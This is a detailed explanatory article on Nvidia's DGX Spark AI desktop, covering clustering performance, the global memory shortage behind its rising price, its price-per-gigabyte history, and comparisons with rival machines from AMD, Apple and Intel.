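| 2 | 128GB, $9,998 | 256GB, $13,900 | One cable, or a switch |
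| 3 | 192GB, $14,997 | 384GB, $20,850 | Three cables, or a switch |
| 4 | 256GB, $19,996 | 512GB, $27,800 | Switch |
| 8 | 512GB, $39,992 | 1TB, $55,600 | Switch |

Two 128GB units provide 256GB for about $6,000 less than four 64GB units, and they don't need a switch. Large clusters of 64GB units are therefore hard to justify on memory alone.

Nvidia recommends connecting two, four or eight units so that the work divides evenly. Three is awkward for tensor parallelism because models tend to have head counts that aren't divisible by three. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has four key-value heads. Nvidia suggests connecting three units in a ring for fine-tuning and small training jobs instead.

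More units don't guarantee more speed. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (official FP8) on 4× DGX Spark*, a user with four 128GB units and a MikroTik CRS812 switch reported about 70 tokens per second, slightly less than Classmethod later got from two units. The software and model release differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra units reduced speed, but they clearly didn't double it. StorageReview considers two units the sensible upper limit for serving models because larger clusters spend a greater share of their time on network communication.

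Some owners connect several units to run a larger model. In *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks*, Ellis (2026) describes how the software company OpenFaaS bought two units and then two more. The company already ran Qwen3.8-27B on a faster graphics card, but found that the model needed careful handling, while larger ones such as DeepSeek or GLM could explore a problem largely unsupervised. Ellis calls buying the last two units "painful and hard to justify", even though they let the company run models too large for any single consumer graphics card.

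### Eight units

Nvidia announced official support for eight-unit clusters at its Berlin conference in October. Delgado writes that Sync can now set them up, although Sync's manual still lists four units as the limit, with support for eight planned for an upcoming release. Owners whose version of Sync can't set up eight units can follow Nvidia's instructions for doing it by hand.

Eight 128GB units have 1TB of memory, enough for the full 753-billion-parameter GLM 5.3, whose NVFP4 version is about 470GB. NVIDIA says models of this class wouldn't start on four 128GB units. Eight 64GB units have the same 512GB in total, so these models probably wouldn't start on them either.

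On the 1TB cluster, GLM 5.3 generated 31 tokens per second for one request with speculative decoding, and 67 in total for eight requests. It processed prompts at 1,600 tokens per second, so an agent would wait about a minute for a 100,000-token prompt. These speeds are usable for one person, and the single-request speed is above the 10 tokens per second per user that StorageReview warns large clusters can fall below.

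Adding units speeds up a model that already fits on one, but by much less than the number of units suggests. With RoCEnante, a faster all-reduce program that Nvidia has been evaluating, Qwen3.8-27B went from about 12 tokens per second on one unit to 52 on eight, a speedup of 4.43 times. Without it, the speedup was 3.05 times. These results imply about 8 milliseconds of overhead per token with the program and 17 without it. Both tests used the same cables, which is good evidence that delay limits these clusters more than bandwidth does.

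Training scales much better. Nvidia trained a small language model with 896.5 million parameters from scratch 7.79 times as fast on eight units as on one, which is 97 percent of the ideal eightfold speedup. Each unit holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. The units communicate only at the end of each step, when they average their gradients.

Little time is lost because exchanging gradients takes only 3.5 percent of each training step, by a rough calculation. In Nvidia's earlier test of a model with the same number of layers, one unit processed about 18,400 tokens per second in batches of 32 sequences. If each sequence has 2,048 tokens, a step takes about 3.6 seconds. Averaging 16-bit gradients across eight units requires each to send about 3GB, which takes an eighth of a second. The units can send some of this data while their chips are still calculating.

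At those speeds, training the model on 18 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, would take eleven days on one unit and a day and a half on eight. The 64GB units would also work, because a model this small needs only about 14GB for its parameters, gradients and optimizer, plus workspace. Eight of them cost almost $16,000 less than eight 128GB units, so they could make sense for a research group that trains many small models, but for few other buyers.

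## The memory shortage and the price

The price of the 128GB DGX Spark rose 74 percent in its first year on sale, although its hardware stayed the same. PC prices in general have risen much less. In June, the research firm IDC forecast that the average PC would cost 17 percent more in 2026 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Memory costs affect the DGX Spark more because it has eight times as much memory as a 16GB laptop. Memory became expensive because demand from AI data centers exceeds what the world's factories can make.

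### How HBM takes up factory space

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. PCs and ordinary servers mostly use a type called DDR5, phones and the DGX Spark use LPDDR5X, and the processors that run large AI models in data centers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

These processors face the same memory bottleneck as a DGX Spark. Nvidia's Blackwell data-center processors read HBM at up to 8 terabytes per second, about 29 times as fast as the DGX Spark reads its LPDDR5X. HBM reaches this speed by stacking DRAM chips and running thousands of vertical connections through them.

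All DRAM is made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A factory can process only so many wafers a month, so a wafer used for HBM can't be used for LPDDR5X. A wafer also yields less memory when it is used for HBM, because the vertical connections take up room on every chip and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99 percent chance of being good, only about 89 percent of the stacks will work. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation, took about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity. It expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4.

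Suppose a factory makes 100 units of ordinary memory a month and moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM. If a unit of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a unit of ordinary memory, the factory loses 10 units of ordinary memory and gains 3.3 units of HBM. Its total output falls by almost 7 percent, even though it processes the same number of wafers.

Gavois (2026), in *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go*, writes that all three companies are moving production to HBM because it is much more profitable than ordinary DRAM. The shortage has probably narrowed that difference. CXMT, a Chinese company that mainly makes ordinary DRAM, had a gross margin of 87 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). Micron, which sells a lot of HBM, forecast a gross margin of 86.25 percent for the autumn.

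Ordinary servers also need more memory, and like HBM, they draw capacity away from phones and PCs. In its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron raised its forecast for growth in server numbers that year from mid-single digits to about 10 percent. A year later, 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that cloud companies and server makers were still adding to their orders because AI agents also create work for general-purpose servers. The DRAM makers responded by putting their most advanced production into server memory.

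### Nvidia's servers use LPDDR5X too

The DGX Spark also competes with Nvidia's own data-center products for LPDDR5X memory. Nvidia's server processors, Grace and its successor Vera, use LPDDR5X as their main memory because it draws less power than DDR5. One Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized AI system, has 36 Vera processors with up to 1.5TB each, for a total of up to 54TB. That is enough for about 420 DGX Sparks with 128GB or 840 with 64GB.

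The same rack has 72 Rubin graphics processors with 288GB of HBM4 each, about 21TB in total. The wafers used for that HBM could have made three times as much ordinary memory, or about 62TB. The rack's LPDDR5X therefore takes nearly as much from the ordinary supply as its HBM does, though people often blame the shortage on HBM alone.

Micron began shipping HBM4 for the Vera Rubin platform in March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). In May, one of its executives said demand exceeded supply for HBM, other DRAM and flash storage.

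The server modules and the DGX Spark's chips come in different packages, but a memory maker can produce both from the same wafers. Nvidia buys enough memory to have leverage with its suppliers. But it earns far more from racks than from small desktops, so it has little reason to prioritize the DGX Spark when LPDDR5X runs short.

### How far memory prices have risen

Large buyers usually pay contract prices, which they agree with memory makers for a quarter or longer. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, forecasts these prices. Another research firm, Counterpoint, tracks the industry's revenue and shipments, which together show how much the average price has changed.

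Counterpoint found that global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments had grown by only about 4 percent, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported. Revenue was thus 4.69 times as high and shipments 1.04 times as high:

$$\frac{4.69}{1.04} \approx 4.5$$

On average, a gigabyte of DRAM cost about four and a half times as much as it had a year before. The average covers every kind of DRAM, so a shift toward more expensive kinds would raise it even if no individual price changed. Such a shift can explain only a small part of an increase this large.

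Most of the increase came before the summer. The average price nearly quadrupled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, an average rise of more than 50 percent a quarter. TrendForce forecast a rise of 13 to 18 percent for the third quarter of 2026, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026).

The table shows TrendForce's forecasts of the change from each quarter to the next. The 2027 forecasts come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

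| Quarter | Expected rise in DRAM prices |
|---|---|
| July to September 2026 | 13–18% |
| October to December 2026 | 10–15% |
| January to March 2027 | 5–10% |
| April to June 2027 | 3–8% |
| July to September 2027 | 0–5% |
| October to December 2027 | 0–5% |

The industry classes LPDDR5X as mobile DRAM because phones use most of it. According to 蘇, phone makers have used up their stocks of cheaper memory and are building fewer phones, but this hasn't left more LPDDR5X for other buyers because memory makers keep moving capacity to servers. TrendForce expected mobile DRAM prices to rise again in the last quarter of 2026, though by less than in the third.

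The DGX Spark's drive uses flash memory, or NAND, so flash prices affect the system as well. TrendForce expects these prices to rise 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, faster than DRAM prices, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Swain reports that Micron's flash prices rose about 30 percent in its quarter ending around the start of September, while its DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high teens.

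Cloud companies have kept buying memory despite price increases that would normally drive buyers away. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

### Micron's outlook for 2027 and 2028

Micron has repeatedly extended its forecast of how long the shortage will last. In December 2025 it said supply would remain well short of demand through 2026 and beyond (MarketBeat, 2025). By June 2026 it expected the shortage to continue beyond 2027 (Li, 2026).

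Micron's autumn forecast was worse. In prepared remarks for an earnings call, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra predicted that the market would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. He added that Micron did not have "line of sight" to when supply and demand would balance again. Swain notes that earlier industry forecasts had put that time in 2028.

Memory sellers benefit when they have customers who fear a shortage and therefore sign longer contracts at higher prices. By autumn, Micron had committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output. Much of it is under multiyear "take-or-pay" contracts, which require customers to pay for the agreed amount even if they no longer want it. In June, Li reported $100 billion in long-term customer deals.

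Still, Micron's earlier forecasts were too optimistic, and customers wouldn't accept such contracts if they expected cheap memory soon. Other evidence points to a severe shortage. In November the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, Kota Nosaka, said that customers were receiving about half the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). That figure probably overstates the gap, since customers who expect to get half an order have a reason to ask for double, but they clearly can't get all they want.

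Long contracts make memory harder to get for buyers without one. If three quarters of next year's output is already sold, the remaining customers have to compete for the last quarter. The contracts can also protect their holders from the steepest price increases. 蘇 reports that the price of some server memory rose more slowly than the market average because long-term agreements limited it to a set range. Whether Nvidia or its partners have such an agreement for the LPDDR5X in the DGX Spark isn't public.

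### What could bring relief sooner

TrendForce, whose forecast for 2027 is the most optimistic evidence, still expects DRAM prices to rise, but more slowly. DRAM will cost 8 percent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026 if all four quarters come in at the bottom of their forecast ranges, and 31 percent more if they come in at the top. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, which would still leave them several times as high as in 2025.

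New factories will add supply, but slowly. Micron has brought forward the first wafers from its new Idaho factory to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat. Mehrotra cautioned that a new factory's production becomes meaningful only a few quarters after its first output, which means 2028 for Idaho. Liang (2026), in *Micron*, likewise reported in September that significant new supply might not begin to arrive until 2028. Micron plans to start installing equipment at its new Hiroshima factory only in the second half of that year.

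Spending more can't shorten these times much. The investment platform moomoo's summary of Micron's June earnings call lists long construction times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers among the obstacles. It also notes that moving to a newer manufacturing process adds less capacity than it used to. Memory makers have relied on such moves to get more memory from existing factories. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), for example, named a newer process as the main source of growth in the company's flash output for 2026.

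Even so, output should grow much faster than it did over the past year. Micron expects industry shipments of DRAM and flash to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in each of the next two years, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). That would raise shipments by about half over two years. However, HBM shipments will grow faster than shipments of ordinary DRAM, so LPDDR5X buyers will get less of the increase.

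CXMT, which isn't one of the three big memory companies, could help ease the shortage. TrendForce reports that it made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and it has recently gone public, so it has money to expand. It has also reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X. CXMT could help even if its memory never went into a DGX Spark, because Chinese phone makers that bought more from it would need less LPDDR5X from Nvidia's suppliers. But with an 87 percent margin, CXMT is charging as much as buyers will pay rather than undercutting the market, so its added supply hasn't yet brought prices down.

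Weaker demand for phones and PCs has done little so far, because the capacity it frees goes to servers. A fall in demand from cloud companies would have a much larger effect, and TrendForce's own estimates give a reason to take that possibility seriously. It expects the cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 50 percent in 2027. If they spend 100 units in 2026, the forecasts divide as follows:

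| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 150 |
| Memory and flash | 47 | 102 |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 |

The whole increase would go to memory, and the companies would spend less than before on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. They seem unlikely to accept that for long. They could order fewer servers or, as they have begun to do, servers with less memory. Swain cites TrendForce's finding that since the first half of 2026, cloud providers and manufacturers have fitted some servers with modules of 32GB or 64GB instead of 96GB or 128GB.

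Nvidia made the same kind of adjustment when it halved the DGX Spark's memory. If enough memory buyers cut back this way, demand will fall and prices may stop rising earlier than Micron expects. Prices would probably return to 2025 levels only if AI spending fell sharply. Someone who waits until late 2027 to buy a DGX Spark is more likely to pay a higher price than a lower one.

### What the 128GB model has cost

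Nvidia raised the price of its own 128GB unit twice after launch. The first increase, in February 2026, was 17.5 percent, from $3,999 to $4,699. In a notice on its developer forum, Nvidia attributed the increase to "worldwide constraints in memory supply". It said that the hardware hadn't changed, that the new price applied in every region and that customers who had already ordered would pay the old price. Partners set their own prices, and Nvidia referred customers to them for questions about those prices.

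Nvidia's explanation mentions only memory, but heise's *AI Workstation Nvidia DGX Spark* pointed out that the machine's drive was exposed to the same shortage. Nvidia's unit has 4TB of flash storage, while many of its partners' versions start at 1TB.

The second increase, around the start of October, was much larger, raising the price 48 percent to $6,950. Funk gives $6,995, and Gavois, citing The Register, says nearly $7,000, which is compatible with either figure. The $45 difference changes the price per gigabyte by only 35 cents.

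Nvidia's price lagged well behind memory prices. Average DRAM prices nearly quadrupled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, yet Nvidia had raised the DGX Spark's price only once by then. It was probably still building machines with memory it had bought earlier or at prices it had agreed earlier. Once that memory ran out, new machines cost more to build.

Shops were even slower to raise their prices. In February, Nvidia acknowledged in its notice that Amazon and the American chain Micro Center were still selling the machine for $3,999. In September, partner systems generally cost about $1,000 more than Nvidia's $4,699, but Funk writes that buyers could still find a machine for close to $3,999. A buyer could therefore have bought the 128GB version in September for about $1,000 less than the 64GB version cost in October.

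Prices for the 128GB machines varied widely in early October. HardverFokusz.hu's *Érkezik az Nvidia olcsóbb DGX Spark platformja* (2026) put them at $7,000 to $9,000, while Olšan's *Nvidia „zlevnila“ svůj Arm počítač DGX Spark* reported prices of about $6,000 to $8,000 on Nvidia's website. The cheapest there was the ASUS Ascent with a 1TB drive, at $5,999, but the site listed every model as sold out. Dell also charged less than Nvidia later that month, so it may be worth comparing sellers and drive sizes before buying a 128GB machine.

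### Price per gigabyte

Dividing each price by the memory gives a rough measure of how much less a buyer now gets for the money.

| Machine | Date | Price | Price per gigabyte of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128GB, as first announced | January 2025 | $3,000 | $23 |
| 128GB, Nvidia's own | October 2025 | $3,999 | $31 |
| 128GB, Nvidia's own | February 2026 | $4,699 | $37 |
| 128GB, Nvidia's own | October 2026 | $6,950 | $54 |
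| 128GB, ASUS with 1TB drive | October 2026 | $5,999 | $47 |
| 64GB, partners only | October 2026 | $4,999 | $78 |

Per gigabyte of memory, the 64GB version costs two and a half times as much as the original. This comparison puts the smaller machine at a disadvantage, because the price also covers the GB10, the network card, the drive and the case. Those parts cost about the same with either amount of memory, but in the 64GB version their cost is divided among half as many gigabytes.

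The difference between the two versions shows more directly what a buyer pays for extra memory:

$$\frac{\$6{,}950 - \$4{,}999}{128 - 64} = \frac{\$1{,}951}{64} \approx \$30\ \text{per gigabyte}$$

The $1,951 gap doesn't measure what the memory chips cost. The 64GB machine may have a smaller drive, so part of the gap may pay for flash storage, and the two machines have different sellers. The gap shrinks to $1,000, or about $16 per gigabyte, if the comparison uses the ASUS machine instead of Nvidia's. That may be closer to the price of the memory alone, but ASUS sets its own price and could be charging less for other reasons.

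A comparison with HBM also suggests that $30 per gigabyte is too high for the LPDDR5X chips. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes, which is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. If LPDDR5X sold for $30 per gigabyte, a wafer of it would bring in about as much as a wafer of HBM4 priced at $90 per gigabyte, and memory makers would have little reason to make HBM. Contracts could hold HBM prices below their market level for a while, but probably not by that much.

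The rest of the $30 would be margin, and outsiders can't tell how large it is. Olšan suspects that Nvidia, whose average gross margin is 75 percent, didn't want to give any of that up. If a gigabyte of memory becomes $10 more expensive, a company that wants to earn the same number of dollars per machine raises its price by $10 per gigabyte, but one that insists on a 75 percent margin has to raise it by $40, because the $10 can be only a quarter of the increase.

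Memory could account for the whole increase in the 128GB model's price, but only under fairly strong assumptions. The price has risen by $2,951 since launch. If LPDDR5X became 4.5 times as expensive, like DRAM on average, and Nvidia added nothing on top, the memory in each machine must have cost about $840 at launch:

$$\$840 \times (4.5 - 1) \approx \$2{,}950$$

That would have been 21 percent of the original price, or $6.60 per gigabyte, and it implies about $30 per gigabyte now. The HBM comparison makes the $30 figure doubtful. More expensive flash explains part of the increase, and a higher profit per machine may explain some of the rest. Olšan wonders whether Nvidia earns more on the 64GB version than it did on the 128GB one in 2025, but concludes that nobody can tell without knowing what Nvidia paid for its parts then and now.

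### A cheaper way in, or more money for less

Technology journalists disagreed about the 64GB version mainly because they compared it with different prices. Kampman called it a "lifeline" for people who run AI at home, and HardverFokusz.hu wrote that it makes the DGX Spark considerably easier to afford. Both compared it with the 128GB machines on sale in October 2026, which cost at least $1,000 more and often at least $2,000 more.

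Gavois and Olšan compared the $4,999 price with the launch price. Gavois subtitled his article "Payer plus pour avoir moins" ("pay more to get less") and mocks Nvidia's statement that the new version gives developers more possibilities. Olšan finds it bizarre that Nvidia presents the machine as cheaper when it costs more than the original did at launch, even though the original had twice the memory.

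Current prices are the useful comparison for someone buying now, because nobody can order at the 2025 price any more. The 64GB version costs 28 percent less than Nvidia's 128GB unit and still runs the models of around 30 billion parameters that many owners would choose. But the saving is smaller for a buyer who can find the ASUS in stock at $5,999. It has twice the memory for 20 percent more money, which is a much better deal for anyone who might want a larger model later.

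The launch price matters more for judging Nvidia's marketing. Calling a $4,999 machine more affordable without mentioning that a better one cost $3,999 a year earlier invites reactions like Gavois's and Olšan's.

Gavois goes further and blames Nvidia for much of the shortage, calling it both the engine of the crisis and, in scare quotes, its "victim". Calling it the engine is largely fair. Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI processors, and every one it sells for a data center needs HBM. Its racks also use terabytes of LPDDR5X. But cloud companies share the responsibility, because they decide how many servers to buy, and those that design their own AI chips need HBM too. If Nvidia sold fewer processors, its rivals would probably sell more, so demand for memory would fall by less than Nvidia's share.

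Nvidia is only partly a victim of higher memory costs. They hurt the DGX Spark, but the spending behind them has made the company's data-center business enormously profitable. The DGX Spark is a tiny part of Nvidia's sales, so the company could have absorbed some of the increase, but it chose to raise the price, as most companies would.

The smaller version also brings in more revenue from scarce memory, an advantage for Nvidia that neither reading covers. The same 128GB of LPDDR5X can go into one machine that sells for $6,950 or two that sell for $9,998 together. Two machines bring in 44 percent more revenue, although they need two GB10 chips and part of the money goes to the partners. Nvidia can also supply twice as many DGX Sparks this way. Every 128GB model on its website was sold out in early October, so Nvidia may have halved the memory as much to keep machines in stock as to lower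 the price.

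## What rival machines and rented models cost

In late 2026, an Apple desktop with the same 64GB of memory and more than twice the bandwidth cost $1,200 less than the $4,999 DGX Spark. A Windows machine with 128GB and a chip much like the GB10 cost $1,000 more than the Spark, while AMD-based mini PCs with 64GB cost less than half the Spark's price. The 64GB Spark makes most sense for someone who wants Nvidia's software on Linux or plans to connect several units.

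The November prices below come from manufacturers' US stores. Most of the prices appear in Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), which checked six machines on 28 November. The speeds are StorageReview's results for one request to Qwen3.8-27B in a 4-bit format.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Tokens per second | Software | Price | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
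| DGX Spark, partner version | 64GB | 273 | 11.0 | Linux, CUDA | $4,999 | October |
| DGX Spark, Nvidia's own | 128GB | 273 | – | Linux, CUDA | $6,950–$6,995 | October |
| ASUS Ascent GX10 (GB10) | 128GB | 273 | – | Linux, CUDA | $5,999, sold out | November |
| Dell Pro Precision (GB10) | 128GB | 273 | 11.2 | Linux, CUDA | $7,901 | November |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128GB | – | – | Windows, CUDA | $6,000 | November |
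| Dell Creator Edition (RTX Spark) | 128GB | – | – | Windows, CUDA | $7,590 | November |
| GMKtec, Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 64GB | 256 | – | Windows or Linux | $2,349 | October |
| GMKtec, Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128GB | 256 | – | Windows or Linux | $3,500 | November |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 128GB | 256 | – | Windows or Linux | $3,999 | June |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 | 128GB | – | – | Windows or Linux | $4,799 | November |
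| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 64GB | 614 | – | macOS, MLX | $3,799 | September |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128GB | 614 | – | macOS, MLX | $5,899 | Fall |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96GB | 1,200 | – | macOS, MLX | $5,499 | August |
| Corsair V20C, Intel graphics card | 32GB on the card | 608 | 19.8 | Linux, SYCL | $4,000 | November |

### AMD's cheaper memory

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, code-named Strix Halo, is the rival chip most like the GB10. It also has a CPU and GPU that share one pool of LPDDR5X memory. Its 256-bit interface makes 8 billion transfers a second, for a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second, 6 percent less than the GB10's. Plain decoding should therefore run at nearly the same speed.

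GMKtec, which makes mini PCs, charged $2,349 in October for a 64GB machine with this chip. In late November, its 128GB version cost $3,500 with a 1TB drive or $3,650 with 2TB. The 128GB version has twice the memory of the 64GB DGX Spark and costs about 30 percent less. GMKtec charges around $20 per gigabyte for the extra 64GB, compared with $30 based on Nvidia's prices, which suggests that part of Nvidia's $30 is margin.

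AMD sells a rival computer, the Ryzen AI Halo. *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo* (Khullar, 2026) reported in June that it had 128GB of memory and cost $700 less than Nvidia's machine did at the time.

AMD's newer chips support more memory than any single DGX Spark has. In October, *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field* (Amir, 2026) reported that machines with these chips, code-named Gorgon Halo, already offered 192GB. That is enough for the 160GB of parameters in DeepSeek v4 Flash, which needs two 128GB DGX Sparks. Beelink's 128GB machine with one of the newer chips costs $4,799. If another 64GB cost what GMKtec charges for that much, a 192GB version would cost around $6,000.

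AMD's main hardware weakness is slower arithmetic. In theory, the GB10 can do about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 about 59 trillion. The GB10's lead grows at four bits because Blackwell has dedicated circuits for that format. The difference in arithmetic speed has little effect on decode for one user, but an AMD owner should expect to wait longer for the machine to process a long prompt.

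### Apple's faster memory

The Mac Studio, Apple's small professional desktop, is the strongest competitor at 64GB. Apple (2026) announced the current version in August with either an M5 Max or an M5 Ultra chip. The M5 Max reads memory at up to 614 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a dense 27-billion-parameter model that takes up 15GB can generate at most about 40 tokens per second with plain decoding, compared with 18 on the DGX Spark.

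Around Labor Day, the American retailer Abt listed an M5 Max Mac Studio with 64GB of memory and a 1TB drive at $3,799 (*Apple Mac Studio Desktop M5 Max 64GB Unified Memory 1TB SSD*). With 128GB and 2TB it was $5,899 (*Apple Z1U4000F2 Mac Studio Desktop Apple M5 Max 128GB Unified Memory*), more than $1,000 below the price of Nvidia's 128GB unit. Someone who only wants to run a model of about 30 billion parameters could spend even less, because the faster M5 Max starts at $3,100 with 48GB, according to Daring Fireball's *Update Regarding the Base Prices of the M5 Max Mac Studio* (2026). Memory has become more expensive since then, so these prices may have risen too.

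The M5 Ultra starts at $5,499 with 96GB. That is $500 more than the 64GB DGX Spark, for 50% more memory and 4.4 times the bandwidth. MacRumors' *Mac Studio Buyer's Guide* recommends the M5 Max for most people because its processor, graphics, memory and bandwidth are enough for most professional work. It also warns that the cheapest Ultra has less memory than the 128GB available with the M5 Max. For local AI, according to the guide, the Ultra's main advantage is in the 256GB and 512GB versions, which can hold models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The guide undervalues the 96GB version for running models of 30 to 120 billion parameters, most of which fit and should decode about twice as fast as on the M5 Max.

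Macs have been slow at prefill, the processing of the prompt, which depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. The M5 chips add circuits for matrix multiplication to every graphics core. Apple says that in its own tests, the M5 Max processed prompts up to 3.9 times as fast as the M4 Max. Those tests compare two Apple chips, so they don't show whether the Mac has caught up with the GB10.

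### RTX Spark and the 128GB partner systems

Nvidia's RTX Spark desktops compete with its own DGX Spark. Walker describes them as having a 20-core processor, 6,144 CUDA cores, up to 128GB of unified memory and a peak of 1 petaflop, the same headline figures as the GB10. They run Windows and include a Linux environment for developers. ASUS, Dell and MSI began selling them on 18 November, a month after the first RTX Spark laptops went on sale.

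Ten days later, Microsoft had its Surface RTX Spark Dev Box in stock for $6,000 with 128GB and a 2TB drive. For $1,000 more than a 64GB DGX Spark, the buyer gets twice the memory and still has Nvidia's software. At about $16 per extra gigabyte, it is one of the better deals in the table. It would suit someone who also wants to use the machine as their everyday PC, as long as their programs run on Windows for Arm processors.

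A discounted 128GB GB10 system would be just as attractive, but by late November they were hard to find. Clark had reported in October that Dell's version cost $1,000 less than Nvidia's own. On 28 November, Dell's default configuration, with a 2TB drive, cost $7,901, over $900 more than Nvidia's October price. Choosing a smaller drive saved roughly $400. ASUS still listed the Ascent GX10 at $5,999, but it was out of stock.

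### A PC with a graphics card

A graphics card has its own memory, which is usually faster than a GB10's but much smaller. Corsair's FlexPrime V20C, a $4,000 desktop PC, has an Intel Arc Pro B70 card with 32GB of memory and a bandwidth of 608 gigabytes per second. Qwen3.8-27B takes about 16.5GB in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, which leaves room for a conversation of more than 100,000 tokens. An 80-billion-parameter model in 4 bits would not fit on the card.

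People who already have a suitable PC can buy the card alone. Intel launched it at $949 in March, but by August it cost between $1,300 and $1,779, according to *Arc Pro B70 prices jumped* (Popular AI, 2026). Even the higher price is just over a third of that of a 64GB DGX Spark. The card can draw 230 watts on top of what the rest of the PC uses, so the PC will probably be hotter and noisier than a small desktop computer.

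### The same model on four machines

StorageReview tested Qwen3.8-27B on four machines costing less than $6,000, including Dell's 64GB GB10 computer. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collected the results. All four ran the Q4_K_M version in llama.cpp.

| Machine | One request (tokens per second) | Eight requests, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Corsair V20C, Intel Arc Pro B70 | 19.8 | 35.4 |
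| ASUS ProArt GR1X, RTX Spark | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N, RTX Spark | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, GB10 with 64GB | 11.0 | 35.3 |

For a single request, the Corsair was 1.8 times as fast as the Dell. It has 2.2 times the memory bandwidth, so it used that bandwidth somewhat less efficiently. With eight requests at once, its lead disappeared. The Dell's total output rose 3.2-fold and the Corsair's only 1.8-fold, because serving several requests together depends more on arithmetic and software than on memory bandwidth.

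The RTX Spark machines' 19 percent lead over the Dell on a single request is less certain. The Dell and the Corsair ran Linux and were tested with prompts of 8,192 tokens. The ASUS and MSI ran Windows, and StorageReview didn't give the length of their prompts. If theirs were shorter, the ASUS and MSI had less text to process for each new token.

StorageReview's review of the Dell, published on 25 November, also provides the independent comparison of the two memory sizes that Nvidia's own test lacked. According to Voltgrid News, the 64GB and 128GB versions were equally fast until the smaller one ran out of memory at 58.8GB. That is within the 57 to 60GB estimated earlier for a 64GB unit.

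None of these four machines has an AMD or Apple unified-memory chip, but bandwidth allows a rough estimate. Reading 16.5GB for every token would limit the Dell to about 16.5 tokens per second and the Corsair to 37. The Dell reached 67 percent of its limit and the Corsair 54 percent. The same range would give:

| Chip | Estimated tokens per second, one request |
|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 8–10 |
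| Apple M5 Max | 20–25 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 39–48 |

Software could change any of these numbers a lot. OpenZeka got 48 tokens per second from the same model on a GB10, more than four times StorageReview's result, by using speculative decoding and shorter prompts. Macs and AMD machines can use speculative decoding too. A fair comparison would use the best software available for each machine, rather than compare OpenZeka's result with one from a Mac running without speculative decoding.

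### When a slower writer finishes first

A machine with fast memory can still take longer to finish a job if it processes prompts slowly. Suppose machine A, whose chip is strong in arithmetic, processes 2,000 prompt tokens per second and generates 20 output tokens per second, while machine B, whose chip is strong in memory bandwidth, processes 500 and generates 40. These speeds are invented.

| Job | Machine A | Machine B |
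|---|---|---|
| 500-token prompt, 500-token reply | 25 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 20,000-token prompt, 500-token reply | 35 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Same, with all but 1,000 tokens cached | 26 seconds | 15 seconds |

Machine A is 1.5 milliseconds faster per prompt token and 25 milliseconds slower per reply token. It finishes first only when the uncached part of the prompt is more than about 17 times as long as the reply.

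Chat rarely reaches that ratio, so bandwidth should be the deciding factor for someone who mostly chats. Coding agents often reach it when they first open a project, but much less often afterward if caching works. The GB10's computing power is therefore most valuable for fine-tuning and for work that keeps adding new text, such as searching through hundreds of contracts.

### What CUDA and the network card are worth

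CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing programs that run on its graphics processors. Researchers usually write and test new AI software on Nvidia hardware first, so their code is more likely to work on a GB10 than on a Mac or an AMD chip. Most of the speedups described earlier, including NVFP4 and the fast draft methods for Nemotron, were also developed for Nvidia's chips.

This matters a lot to a developer but very little to someone who only wants to chat with a popular model, since programs such as llama.cpp run on all of these machines. Apple's free framework, MLX, can run and fine-tune models. A buyer who needs CUDA can also get it in an RTX Spark machine or an ordinary PC with an Nvidia card.

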